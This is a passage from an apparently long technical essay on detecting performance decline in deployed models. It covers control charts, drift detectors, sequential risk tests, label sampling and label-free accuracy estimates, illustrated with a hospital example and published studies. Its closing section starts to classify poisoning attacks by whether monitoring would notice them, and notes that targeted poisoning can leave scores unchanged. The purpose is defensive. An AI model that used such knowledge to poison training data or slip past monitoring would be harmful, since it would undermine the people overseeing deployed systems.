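| 2 | 91.6% | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 1.90 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 92.0% | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 2.09 | 5.21, alarm |

Operators compare such schemes by average run length, the expected number of windows before an alarm. According to the SAS documentation, it should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. For an unchanged hospital model, the average run length is about 930 windows with the CUSUM and 740 with the three-sigma limit. After true accuracy falls to 91.5%, it is four or five windows with the CUSUM and seven with the three-sigma limit. The CUSUM's advantage is greater for smaller falls. At a true accuracy of 92.4%, it takes about 10 windows to raise an alarm, while the three-sigma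 limit takes about 32.

The CUSUM accumulates evidence across windows, so it also accumulates any error in the baseline. Suppose the true accuracy has always been 93.0%, but the hospital recorded a baseline of 93.5% from a test of 10,000 patients, which is two standard errors too high. The CUSUM would give a false alarm about every 45 windows instead of every 930.

After a repair or an update, the hospital can detect a remaining fault sooner by starting the total above zero, for example at half of h. JMP's documentation attributes this "head start" to Lucas and Crosier, who found that it has little effect when the process has not changed.

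### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

A CUSUM needs a target. The Drift Detection Method finds its own by using the lowest error rate it has seen so far. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for models that keep learning from a stream of cases, each of which reveals its correct answer soon after the prediction. It works as follows:

1. After case i, compute the error rate over all cases so far, p_i, and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
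2. Whenever p_i + s_i reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. Give a warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min, and start to save the new cases.
4. Declare drift when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min. Train a new model on the cases saved since the warning and start again.

If the error falls again after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

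Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets in which they knew when the rule changed. On one of them, a neural network's final error was 48.9% without the method and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little or nothing on most of the datasets. They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales. A decision tree predicting price movements on the last day had an error of 10.4% with the method, 12.5% when trained on the last year of data and 18.7% when trained on all the data. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should drift, the method never raised an alarm. These experiments mostly measure how well the model recovers. They provide less evidence of how often the alarm is right, and for the electricity data nobody knew whether or when drift had occurred.

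For a fixed model like the hospital's, a long good record delays the alarm, because the method calculates the error rate over every case since the start. Suppose the error rate has been 6.5% for 10,000 patients and then rises to 8.5%. A typical run would reach the drift level after about 3,500 more patients. If the rise came after 100,000 patients, it would take about 8,600 more. If it came after only 1,000, the drift level would be so high that the error rate would typically never reach it.

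ADWIN (adaptive windowing) deals with the long memory by discarding old results. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it, in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, so that users would not have to guess how fast their data would change. The algorithm stores a window of recent results and tries many ways to split it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance plausibly explains, it deletes the oldest results and tests again. The window therefore grows while performance is stable and shrinks after a change. The permitted difference depends on the sizes of the two parts, the variance and a chosen false-alarm level δ, which the algorithm lowers to account for the many splits it tests.

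Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on both false alarms and missed changes, but the bounds are conservative. With 5,000 patients on each side of the split and δ = 0.05, the hospital's error rate would have to change by about three percentage points before ADWIN cut the window. Once ADWIN has discarded the old results, it also can't compare new ones with the approved baseline, so it can miss a slow decline, as a rolling baseline can.

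### Tests that stay valid under continual checking

An ordinary confidence limit keeps its stated error rate only if the operator fixes the number of cases in advance and looks once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows this with a simulation of random ones and zeros whose true mean was 0.6. A standard lower bound for the mean, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, kept to that rate when it was computed once at a preset sample size. When it was recomputed as data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. An operator can divide the 10% among all the planned looks, but the test then becomes much less able to detect real changes.

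A bet can be designed to avoid the problem. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each case that the error rate is above some permitted level m. After each case the gambler's wealth K changes by

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ(e_t − m))

where e_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the case. If the error rate is really m or lower, the game is fair or unfavourable and the gambler can't expect to gain. A theorem by the French mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 dollars to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

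Podkopaev and Ramdas build their test on bounds from this family. They call the expected loss of a model its risk. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is simply the error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that it is willing to accept, and the test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: live risk ≤ baseline risk + ε

H₁: live risk > baseline risk + ε

The procedure computes an upper confidence bound U on the baseline risk, which accounts for error in the baseline estimate. After each live case or batch of cases, it computes a lower confidence bound L_t on the live risk that holds at all times simultaneously. It gives a warning once L_t > U + ε. If U can fail with probability δ_S and the sequence L_t with probability δ_T, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The losses must be bounded and the cases independent, but the test needs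 no assumption about how the data shift. When the live distribution keeps changing, the test applies to the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began.

In their experiments, the test distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it corrupted images in batches of 50 and tested for a ten-point rise in error. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye. In a second experiment, on photographs, the model gave a set of possible labels for each image, and they tested for a five-point drop in how often the set contained the right one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm in all of these cases. However,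 the corruptions were artificial, and the true labels were available immediately.

Detecting a small fall with this guarantee takes a lot of data. If the hospital knew its baseline error was exactly 6.5% and tolerated no increase, the best possible bet would need about 1,000 patients to detect a rise to 8.5%. With a tolerance of one point, it would need about 4,300. If the hospital also allows for the uncertainty in a baseline from 10,000 patients, the number rises to about 22,000. With a tolerance of two points, the test isn't designed to react to this rise, because it is within the tolerance.

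The running risk is also slow to show a late fault. After 10,000 patients without a fault, the error rate would have to stay at 8.5% for another 10,000 before the running average exceeded 7.5%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 steps, so an operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 has to set δ to 0.001. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) develop another detection method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* and show that its expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

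Several groups have since extended the approach. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting method to look for violations in a changing data stream. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies risk monitoring to models that adjust themselves while in use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many from another model. This matters most when true labels are scarce.

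In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with one true label per time step, the risk passed the tolerated level at about step 600. The original test detected this at about step 800 and the new one at about step 760. Both tests allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which is higher than most hospitals would accept, and a stricter limit would have made both slower.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes conformal test martingales, a related kind of sequential test, as promising, especially newer weighted versions that can account for shifts in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas had objected that the original versions react to any change in the data distribution, harmful or not.

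Operators no longer have to program such a test themselves, because the Python library MAPIE implements the Podkopaev and Ramdas method. It sets a threshold on reference data, updates the risk as labelled cases arrive, and raises a flag when the lower bound passes the threshold.

### When is a real fall large enough to matter?

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the fall. A service that scores a million cases a day at 93.5% accuracy has a three-sigma limit of 93.43%. A fall to 93.4% would be real and would set off the alarm almost every day, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The hospital has too little data. If its model catches 36 of 50 deteriorating patients one month, sensitivity is 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%, so the result is compatible with both no fall and a disastrous one.

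Naveed and colleagues point out that the threshold for unacceptable behaviour depends on a system's goals and the setting in which people use it. A formula for the standard error can't supply that threshold, but the hospital can make its judgement explicit by estimating roughly how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose 600 patients a year deteriorate. Each point of lost sensitivity then means six more missed patients a year. If the hospital puts the average harm of a missed warning at $2,500, a lost point costs $15,000 a year. Finding the fault, retraining the model and validating it again costs $60,000. A fall of less than four points that lasts a year costs less than the remedy, so four points is a reasonable tolerance. If the hospital put the harm at $10,000, the tolerance would be one point. (It also takes most of a year's outcomes to distinguish a four-point fall from chance, so the hospital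 may care about falls that it cannot yet see.)

Costs can also determine the control limit. The hospital should raise an alarm when the expected cost of ignoring a fault is greater than the expected cost of a needless investigation. This is the case when

P(data | fault) / P(data | no fault) > (P(no fault) / P(fault)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault)

Suppose a fault that lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60% is present in 2% of months. In a month with 50 deteriorating patients, it causes ten extra misses, which together cost $25,000. An investigation that finds nothing costs $4,000. Investigating is then worthwhile if the observed number of misses is more than 49 × 0.16 = 7.84 times as likely with the fault as without it. This happens when the model misses 17 or more of the 50 patients, a sensitivity of 66% or lower.

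| | Three-sigma limit | Limit from costs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when sensitivity is at or below | 62% | 66% |
| Chance of catching the fault each month | 66% | 84% |
| Average time between false alarms | 33 years | 6 years |

With these costs, the conventional three-sigma limit is too strict for one monthly metric, although it was too loose for 100 daily metrics, where it produced 49 false alarms a year. The limit is a convention from industry, and an operator has no reason to keep it if a different limit suits its costs better. The costs and the 2% are guesses, so it is worth checking whether doubling or halving them changes the limit much.

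The hospital also has to decide whether to order a review only when the data show a harmful fall, or whenever the data cannot rule one out. The Podkopaev and Ramdas test follows the first rule, raising an alarm only once the data show that the fall exceeds the tolerance. In a small ward that may take years, and the lack of an alarm doesn't mean that the model is safe. In the month when the model caught 36 of 50 patients, only the second rule would lead to a review. The second rule suits systems whose failures are severe or irreversible, but it will produce many reviews when cases are few.

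### Seasons and cases that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that an unchanged system has a constant expected score, but a hospital in a cold climate may see harder cases every winter. Suppose accuracy is normally 94.5% in summer and 92.5% in winter, for an average of 93.5%. With windows of 5,000 patients and the 92.5% limit, nearly half of the winter windows would set off an alarm. In summer, a two-point drop in accuracy would go undetected in more than half of the windows.

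Sequential tests don't solve this problem, because the winter rise in error is real. The hospital can compare each month with the same month in earlier years, or adjust the baseline for age, diagnosis and route of admission. It needs at least a few years of records to distinguish a seasonal pattern from a coincidence. Weekly and daily patterns are easier to handle, because a window of whole weeks contains every weekday equally often.

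Dependence between cases makes the standard error too small. Gama and colleagues concede that cases collected over long periods are unlikely to be independent and identically distributed, although their formula for s_i relies on that. In the hospital, one faulty blood-pressure monitor may affect ten patients on the same ward, and one patient may appear in the data several times. If 500 cases come in groups of g whose results have a correlation of ρ within the group, the variance grows by a factor of

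1 + (g − 1)ρ

With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 500 cases carry as much information as about 260 independent ones. The correct three-sigma limit would be 88.9%. If the hospital keeps its limit at 90.2%, the false-alarm rate per window rises from 0.135% to about 1.5%. Across 100 metrics checked daily with the same fault, false alarms would rise from 49 to about 540 a year.

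The betting test can also give a false alarm when errors are dependent. During an outbreak of an unusual infection, one wrong prediction makes another more likely, even if the yearly error rate hasn't changed. The gambler can raise the stake after the first few errors and win without any lasting fall in performance. A CUSUM can give a similar false alarm when an outbreak lasts for several windows.

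The simplest fix is to count each patient only once and make the windows long enough that neighbouring ones have little in common. The hospital can also estimate the standard error from the spread of past monthly scores. If scores in normal months have had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the binomial formula gives 1.1, the hospital should use 1.5. This estimate requires about two dozen windows from a period when the system worked properly. The hospital should first remove any seasonal pattern, or the ordinary difference between January and July will widen the limit all year.

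## What can be checked when the correct answers arrive late or never?

Every control limit described so far depends on ground truth, which many operators get late. Suppose the hospital's model predicts deterioration within 14 days. If a fault begins on 1 March, the hospital can't finish scoring the March patients until 14 April, after six weeks of faulty predictions. A lender that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year has to wait at least a year. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and when a warning leads to treatment, the hospital never finds out what would have happened without the treatment.

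Delay also distorts early scores. A patient who deteriorates on the second day gets a label that day, but the hospital can record "did not deteriorate" only after 14 days. Among last week's patients, the only ones with labels are those who deteriorated, so every warning the hospital can check was correct and precision appears to be 100%. The hospital can avoid this by scoring only patients whose 14 days are over, including those who deteriorated early.

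### Labelling a sample

If the answers are missing because finding them takes work, the most dependable remedy is for experts to label a random sample of live cases. Every case has the same chance of selection, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about how the data have changed, but labeling is slow. If a nurse needs ten minutes to review a record, 500 records take 83 hours and give a standard error of 1.1 points. Catching a two-point fall in most windows requires 2,400 records, which take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

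Random samples are especially wasteful when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) includes a dataset of 342,035 cases on which the model is wrong 0.44% of the time. A random sample of 500 would contain about two errors on average, and one sample in nine would contain none.

An operator can estimate the error rate more precisely by reviewing a larger share of the cases where it expects errors. Suppose the hospital's model has low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 patients and gets half of them wrong, but gets only 150 of the other 9,000 wrong, for an overall error rate of 6.5%. The hospital reviews 150 of the low-confidence cases and 350 of the others, then weights the two groups' error rates by 10% and 90%. The standard error is 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for 500 cases chosen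 at random from all patients. Random selection would need about 1,100 reviews to reach 0.74.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine this grouping with unequal selection inside each group:

1. Divide the live cases into groups, for example by age or by predicted class.
2. Give each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within a group, select cases at random, with a higher probability for those that look more likely to be wrong.
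4. Divide each selected case's result by its selection probability relative to a uniform draw, so that the over-sampled cases don't count too much.

They measured the gain by dividing the mean squared error of random sampling by that of their method. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the ratio was about 9. With 500 labels on records of credit-card defaults it was 1.4, and on a smaller set of digits, unequal selection without the groups did better than the combination. If the model's confidence is misleading, the estimate remains unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection, but it can become erratic. If the hospital picks a case that the model got confidently wrong and that had a tiny chance of selection, that case gets a huge weight.

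The mix of groups in the sample also has to change with the population. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its patient mix. Suppose 10% of alerts are false for men and 20% for women. The sample will still give a rate of about 11% after the mix has reversed and the true rate has risen to 19%. The researchers also warn that the same drift can cause errors in labels that software generates, for instance from doctors' notes.

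### Comparing the inputs

The inputs and the model's outputs are available at once, and Naveed and colleagues note that operators use shifts in them as proxies for performance. The simplest comparison takes one variable at a time. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, sorts the variable into bands and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share / baseline share)

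| Age | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 40 to 64 | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
| 65 and over | 45% | 55% | 0.020 |

The total is 0.042. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and a PSI above 0.25 means a large one, so this hospital would do nothing. But these thresholds aren't adjusted for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 live patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

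The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares ages without grouping them into bands. For every age, it compares the share of baseline patients below that age with the share of live patients below it, and takes the largest gap. Here 55% of baseline patients were under 65, compared with 45% of live patients, so the largest gap is at least 0.10. With 10,000 baseline and 500 live patients, chance produces a gap larger than 0.062 only 5% of the time. The test therefore flags a change that the PSI rule classes as minor.

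Testing many variables separately multiplies false alarms, as checking many metrics does. It can also miss a change in how the variables are related. If tall patients used to be heavy and are now light, while short patients have changed the other way, the distributions of height and weight may each look the same as before. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole records. It checks whether records from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble records from the other period. To use the test on images, the operator first converts each one into a list of a few hundred numbers.

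Input tests are useful for monitoring performance only if harmful changes show up in the inputs and harmless ones mostly don't, which is sometimes the case. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* combined the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a classifier that estimated the probability of drift. After a switch to X-ray equipment from a different manufacturer, the p-value fell from 0.41 to below 0.001, and the model's AUC also fell. But Leest and colleagues report that such tests raise too many alarms when operators set the thresholds without domain knowledge.

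### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that among all answers with a probability of 0.8, 80% are correct. An operator can then estimate accuracy without a single label, by averaging them. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being right, the expected accuracy is

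(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.767, or 76.7%

Three answers can't be 76.7% correct, and the chance that all three are right is 43%. But over 5,000 cases with the same mix of probabilities, the true accuracy would usually be within about one percentage point of the estimate.

The hospital can estimate its other metrics in the same way. Suppose the 1,250 patients with a warning have an average risk of 64%, and the other 8,750 have an average risk of 2.3%. The hospital should expect 800 correct warnings and about 200 missed patients, for an estimated sensitivity of about 80%.

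Concept drift can make this estimate wrong without being detected. Suppose doctors change how they treat low blood pressure, and the true probabilities that the three answers are right fall to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Expected accuracy drops to 56.7%. But the patients' records look the same, so the model's confidence scores are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimate stays at 76.7%. Neither the PSI nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect the drift, because the inputs haven't changed.

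Even without concept drift, most neural networks need recalibration. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number chosen on validation data. This corrects general overconfidence on familiar data, but a model calibrated on one population is often miscalibrated on another.

The difference-of-confidence method tries to cancel out the miscalibration:

estimated live accuracy = baseline accuracy − (average baseline confidence − average live confidence)

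If the hospital's model was 93.5% accurate on the baseline cases with an average confidence of 96%, and its average confidence on live cases is 93%, its estimated live accuracy is 90.5%. Simple averaging, which doesn't subtract the 2.5 points of overconfidence, would give 93%. The correction is right only if the model is equally overconfident on live and baseline cases.

### Average thresholded confidence

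Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that uses the baseline in a different way. They call it average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Give each labelled validation case a confidence score. This can be the model's highest class probability or a measure of how concentrated its probabilities are on a few classes.
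2. Find the threshold at which the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them.
3. Keep this threshold, and take the share of unlabelled live cases above it as the estimate of live accuracy.

For the hospital's model, the threshold might be 0.62, because 93.5% of the baseline cases have confidence above that. If only 90% of live cases exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The method requires only that there be as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct ones below it, both in the baseline data and after the data have changed.

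There is no general reason why accuracy and the share above the threshold should change together. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simplified setting with two inputs, one that determines the answer and one that was only correlated with it in the training data. When that correlation weakens, accuracy and the share above the threshold fall together. But if the range of the first input also narrows, ATC overestimates accuracy.

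### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points, run both on the live cases, and use the share of cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The method assumes that the true outcomes vary in the same way as the predictions of one more model would. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, 80% of all such models would predict deterioration and 80% of these patients do deteriorate. Two randomly chosen models then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and a randomly chosen model is also wrong 32% of the time.

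Two models trained on the same outdated records can easily share a mistake. If both learned the old treatment guidelines, they'll agree while both are wrong, and the estimated error will be too low. The method also doubles the computation needed for training.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models to detect failures. It is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data makes the deployed model worse, and it doesn't need the training data after deployment. Its guarantees against false and missed alarms depend on assumptions about the shift. In the experiments, the share of harmful shifts it detected varied noticeably from run to run, so the method needed careful tuning.

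### How large are the errors?

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers, using labels from the new data only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
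| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row. Even its good results are of limited use to the hospital, because an average error of two or three points is as large as the fall the hospital wants to detect. All the methods had large errors in the last row, where the broad categories were the same as in training but the kinds of object within them were new. A hospital that opens a cardiac ward is in a similar position, so its estimates would be least reliable when it had most reason to worry about the model.

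### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

No method can fully remove this weakness. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data is identifiable only if the baseline data and the new inputs together determine the new data's P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. Accuracy is identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single value for it.

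Unlabelled data alone can't establish a model's accuracy. Accuracy depends on how often each kind of case occurs, which can be measured from unlabelled data, and on how often the model is correct for that kind of case, which can't. Two hospitals using the same model could have the same inputs but different outcomes, and therefore different accuracies. Any method that uses only the inputs must give both hospitals the same estimate, which has to be wrong for at least one of them.

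Suppose the hospital notices that its model now issues warnings for 20% of patients, up from 12.5%, but knows nothing else about its live patients. At least three explanations fit these 2,000 warnings per 10,000 patients.

| | Data drift only | Prevalence change only | Faulty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Patients with a warning are as likely to deteriorate as before, and so are the rest | Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | All 750 extra warnings are false |
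| Patients who deteriorate | 1,463 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings | 1,280 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Precision | 64% | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The hospital can calculate its accuracy under either of the first two assumptions by reweighting the baseline results, but it can't tell from the warnings which assumption is right. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a method that is always right about data drift must be wrong about changes in prevalence, and vice versa.

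Estimation can still be useful despite the theorem, because some assumptions are much more plausible than others. If a scanner has been replaced but the diseases are the same, it may be reasonable to assume that the relation between the tissue and the diagnosis hasn't changed. But that assumption has to be supported by knowledge of the hospital or by labels.

### Evidence from scanners and X-rays

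In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text descriptions. They used the model, unchanged, to distinguish tumour from normal tissue in images from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied 33,560 reference images. The other two used scanners from Hamamatsu and Philips. From each of these two, Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them with tumours, and measured how much each batch differed from the reference images.

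By two standard measures, including MMD, the images from both hospitals differed from the reference set about 25 times as much as batches drawn from that set did. Yet AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.25 in every batch from the Hamamatsu scanner and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 with the Philips scanner. By a third measure, the Philips shift was about twice as large as the Hamamatsu shift.

They also calculated a confidence index, which for two equally common classes is

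2 × average of |p − 0.5|

where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. The index is 0 if the model is completely undecided about every image and 1 if it is certain about every one. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in the Hamamatsu batches and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in the Philips batches, so it moved in the same direction as AUC each time.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The 40 batches come from only two hospitals, and they must share images, since 20 batches of 5,000 would require more images than either hospital supplied. The evidence therefore amounts to two comparisons, and an index that rose or fell at random would have matched both a quarter of the time. Like every confidence method, the index can also mislead when a model is confidently wrong.

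Kore and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they consider tracking performance a poor way to detect drift. They studied a classifier for 14 findings using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the X-rays changed in ways that were obvious to radiologists, yet the classifier's average AUC over the 14 findings stayed almost the same. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the change, although with a delay.

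The test was less sensitive to some changes in the patient population than to others. In experiments that artificially raised the share of certain patients, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. It also needed many images. With 500 in each sample, it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 images.

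The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. With the Philips scanner and in Mississauga, the images changed but the AUC barely did. Guan and Zhou consider an alarm in this situation misleading because they want to detect a loss of performance. Kore and colleagues want to detect a change in the patients, so they count the lack of an alarm as a failure.

COVID-19 was not among the classifier's 14 findings, so the AUC could stay high even though the classifier had no output for the new disease. Averaging over the 14 findings also hid larger changes in some of them, and the labels were uncertain because a program had extracted them from the radiologists' reports. None of these facts shows that the classifier had become worse at its original task.

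*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of change experimentally. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer converts these into predictions. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in the last layer, so the predictions don't change. Badea and colleagues made six such changes to two chest X-ray classifiers. The predictions stayed the same to 13 decimal places and a monitor of the outputs raised no alarms, but a monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times.

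They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, with blur, noise, rotation and other distortions. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They also tested which signals could predict the actual damage, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. The shift in the average predicted probability predicted this damage best, with about half the error of a guess based on the average damage. But for losses in AUC, it did worse than such a guess, and an internal signal did better. An operator therefore has to decide which loss matters before choosing a label-free signal. The distortions were artificial, and both classifiers had fallen short of the quality standard set in advance, so the percentages may not carry over to hospitals.

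### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested label-free monitoring on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to the outputs of a classifier rather than to the raw records.

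The test detected shifts towards younger patients and towards patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions. It also detected a shift when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). It found no shift after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. It found no shift from COVID-19 over the whole period, but a 14-day rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

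Many of the detected shifts came with worse predictions. After the changes in blood tests, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The BNP change also lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. When the model was moved from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUC rose by 0.07, but a related measure that gives more weight to precision fell by 0.26. A hospital that tracked only AUC would have recorded an improvement for the younger group.

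These results support label-free monitoring more strongly than the pathology study does, perhaps because the detector used model outputs and so reacted less to changes that don't affect them. However, Subasri and colleagues chose most of the shifts in advance as likely threats, so the results don't show how often an alarm in ordinary use would mean harm.

They also used the alarms to decide when to update the model, and report that during the pandemic this raised AUC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to accept because AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The updates also needed labels, and the best version used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow for the delay in recording outcomes.

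### Valid tests with few labels

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should stop relying on occasional manual checks. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They call a method statistically valid if it has stated error rates and assumptions, so that others can repeat the analysis and regulators can judge it. Their argument covers only predictive models, not generative ones such as language models.

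Their proposal keeps two questions apart. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed:

H₀: baseline distribution = live distribution

If the data have changed, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, as in the Podkopaev and Ramdas test. It bases the tolerance on how large a drop would matter clinically. If this second test also raises an alarm, the hospital looks for the patient groups affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. Testing in two steps keeps the hospital from treating every shift as a failure. It can also reduce the number of labels needed, because the hospital needs a large labelled sample only after the data have changed. The sequential tests described earlier can reduce that number further by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

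The main difficulty is the first test. If it uses only inputs, it can't detect concept drift that leaves them unchanged, so the second test never runs. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs correct answers, and they treat the shortage of these labels as an open problem at every stage. They also concede that tests on records with many variables can require large samples. If the first test detects 60% of harmful shifts and the second independently detects 80%, the sequence catches only 48%.

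The hospital can reduce this risk by labelling a small random sample every month, whether or not anything has raised an alarm. At ten minutes a record, 100 records take about 17 hours. The lower three-sigma limit for a sample of this size is 86.1%. If accuracy fell ten points from 93.5%, the monthly sample would fall below that limit in roughly three months out of four, even if the inputs looked unchanged. Reliably detecting a two-point fall would take about two years of these samples. An alarm from the inputs or the confidence scores would be a reason to label more cases straight away.

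## Which attacks lower measured performance, and which leave it unchanged?

An attack lowers a measured score only if it causes errors on scored cases. A baseline comparison usually detects attacks meant to make a system useless, because they have to cause errors on ordinary cases. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has good reason to avoid causing errors on ordinary cases, so the score may not change.

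*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) draws two distinctions that help predict which attacks will lower measured performance. The first is between indiscriminate attacks, which cause errors on a broad class of inputs, and attacks targeted at a particular input, with degrees in between. The second is between attacks that interfere with training and attacks that exploit weaknesses in a finished model. Attacks on a finished model leave it unchanged, so its result on a frozen test set can't change.

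Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, divide the field more finely. These are the kinds that matter most for monitoring:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Visible on a frozen test set? | Visible in labelled live cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data to make the model worse across the board | Yes, if the baseline is older than the attack | Yes, once enough labels are in |
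| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model gets a few chosen cases, or one group, wrong | Only if the set contains such cases | As a few scattered errors, or a fall in one subgroup |
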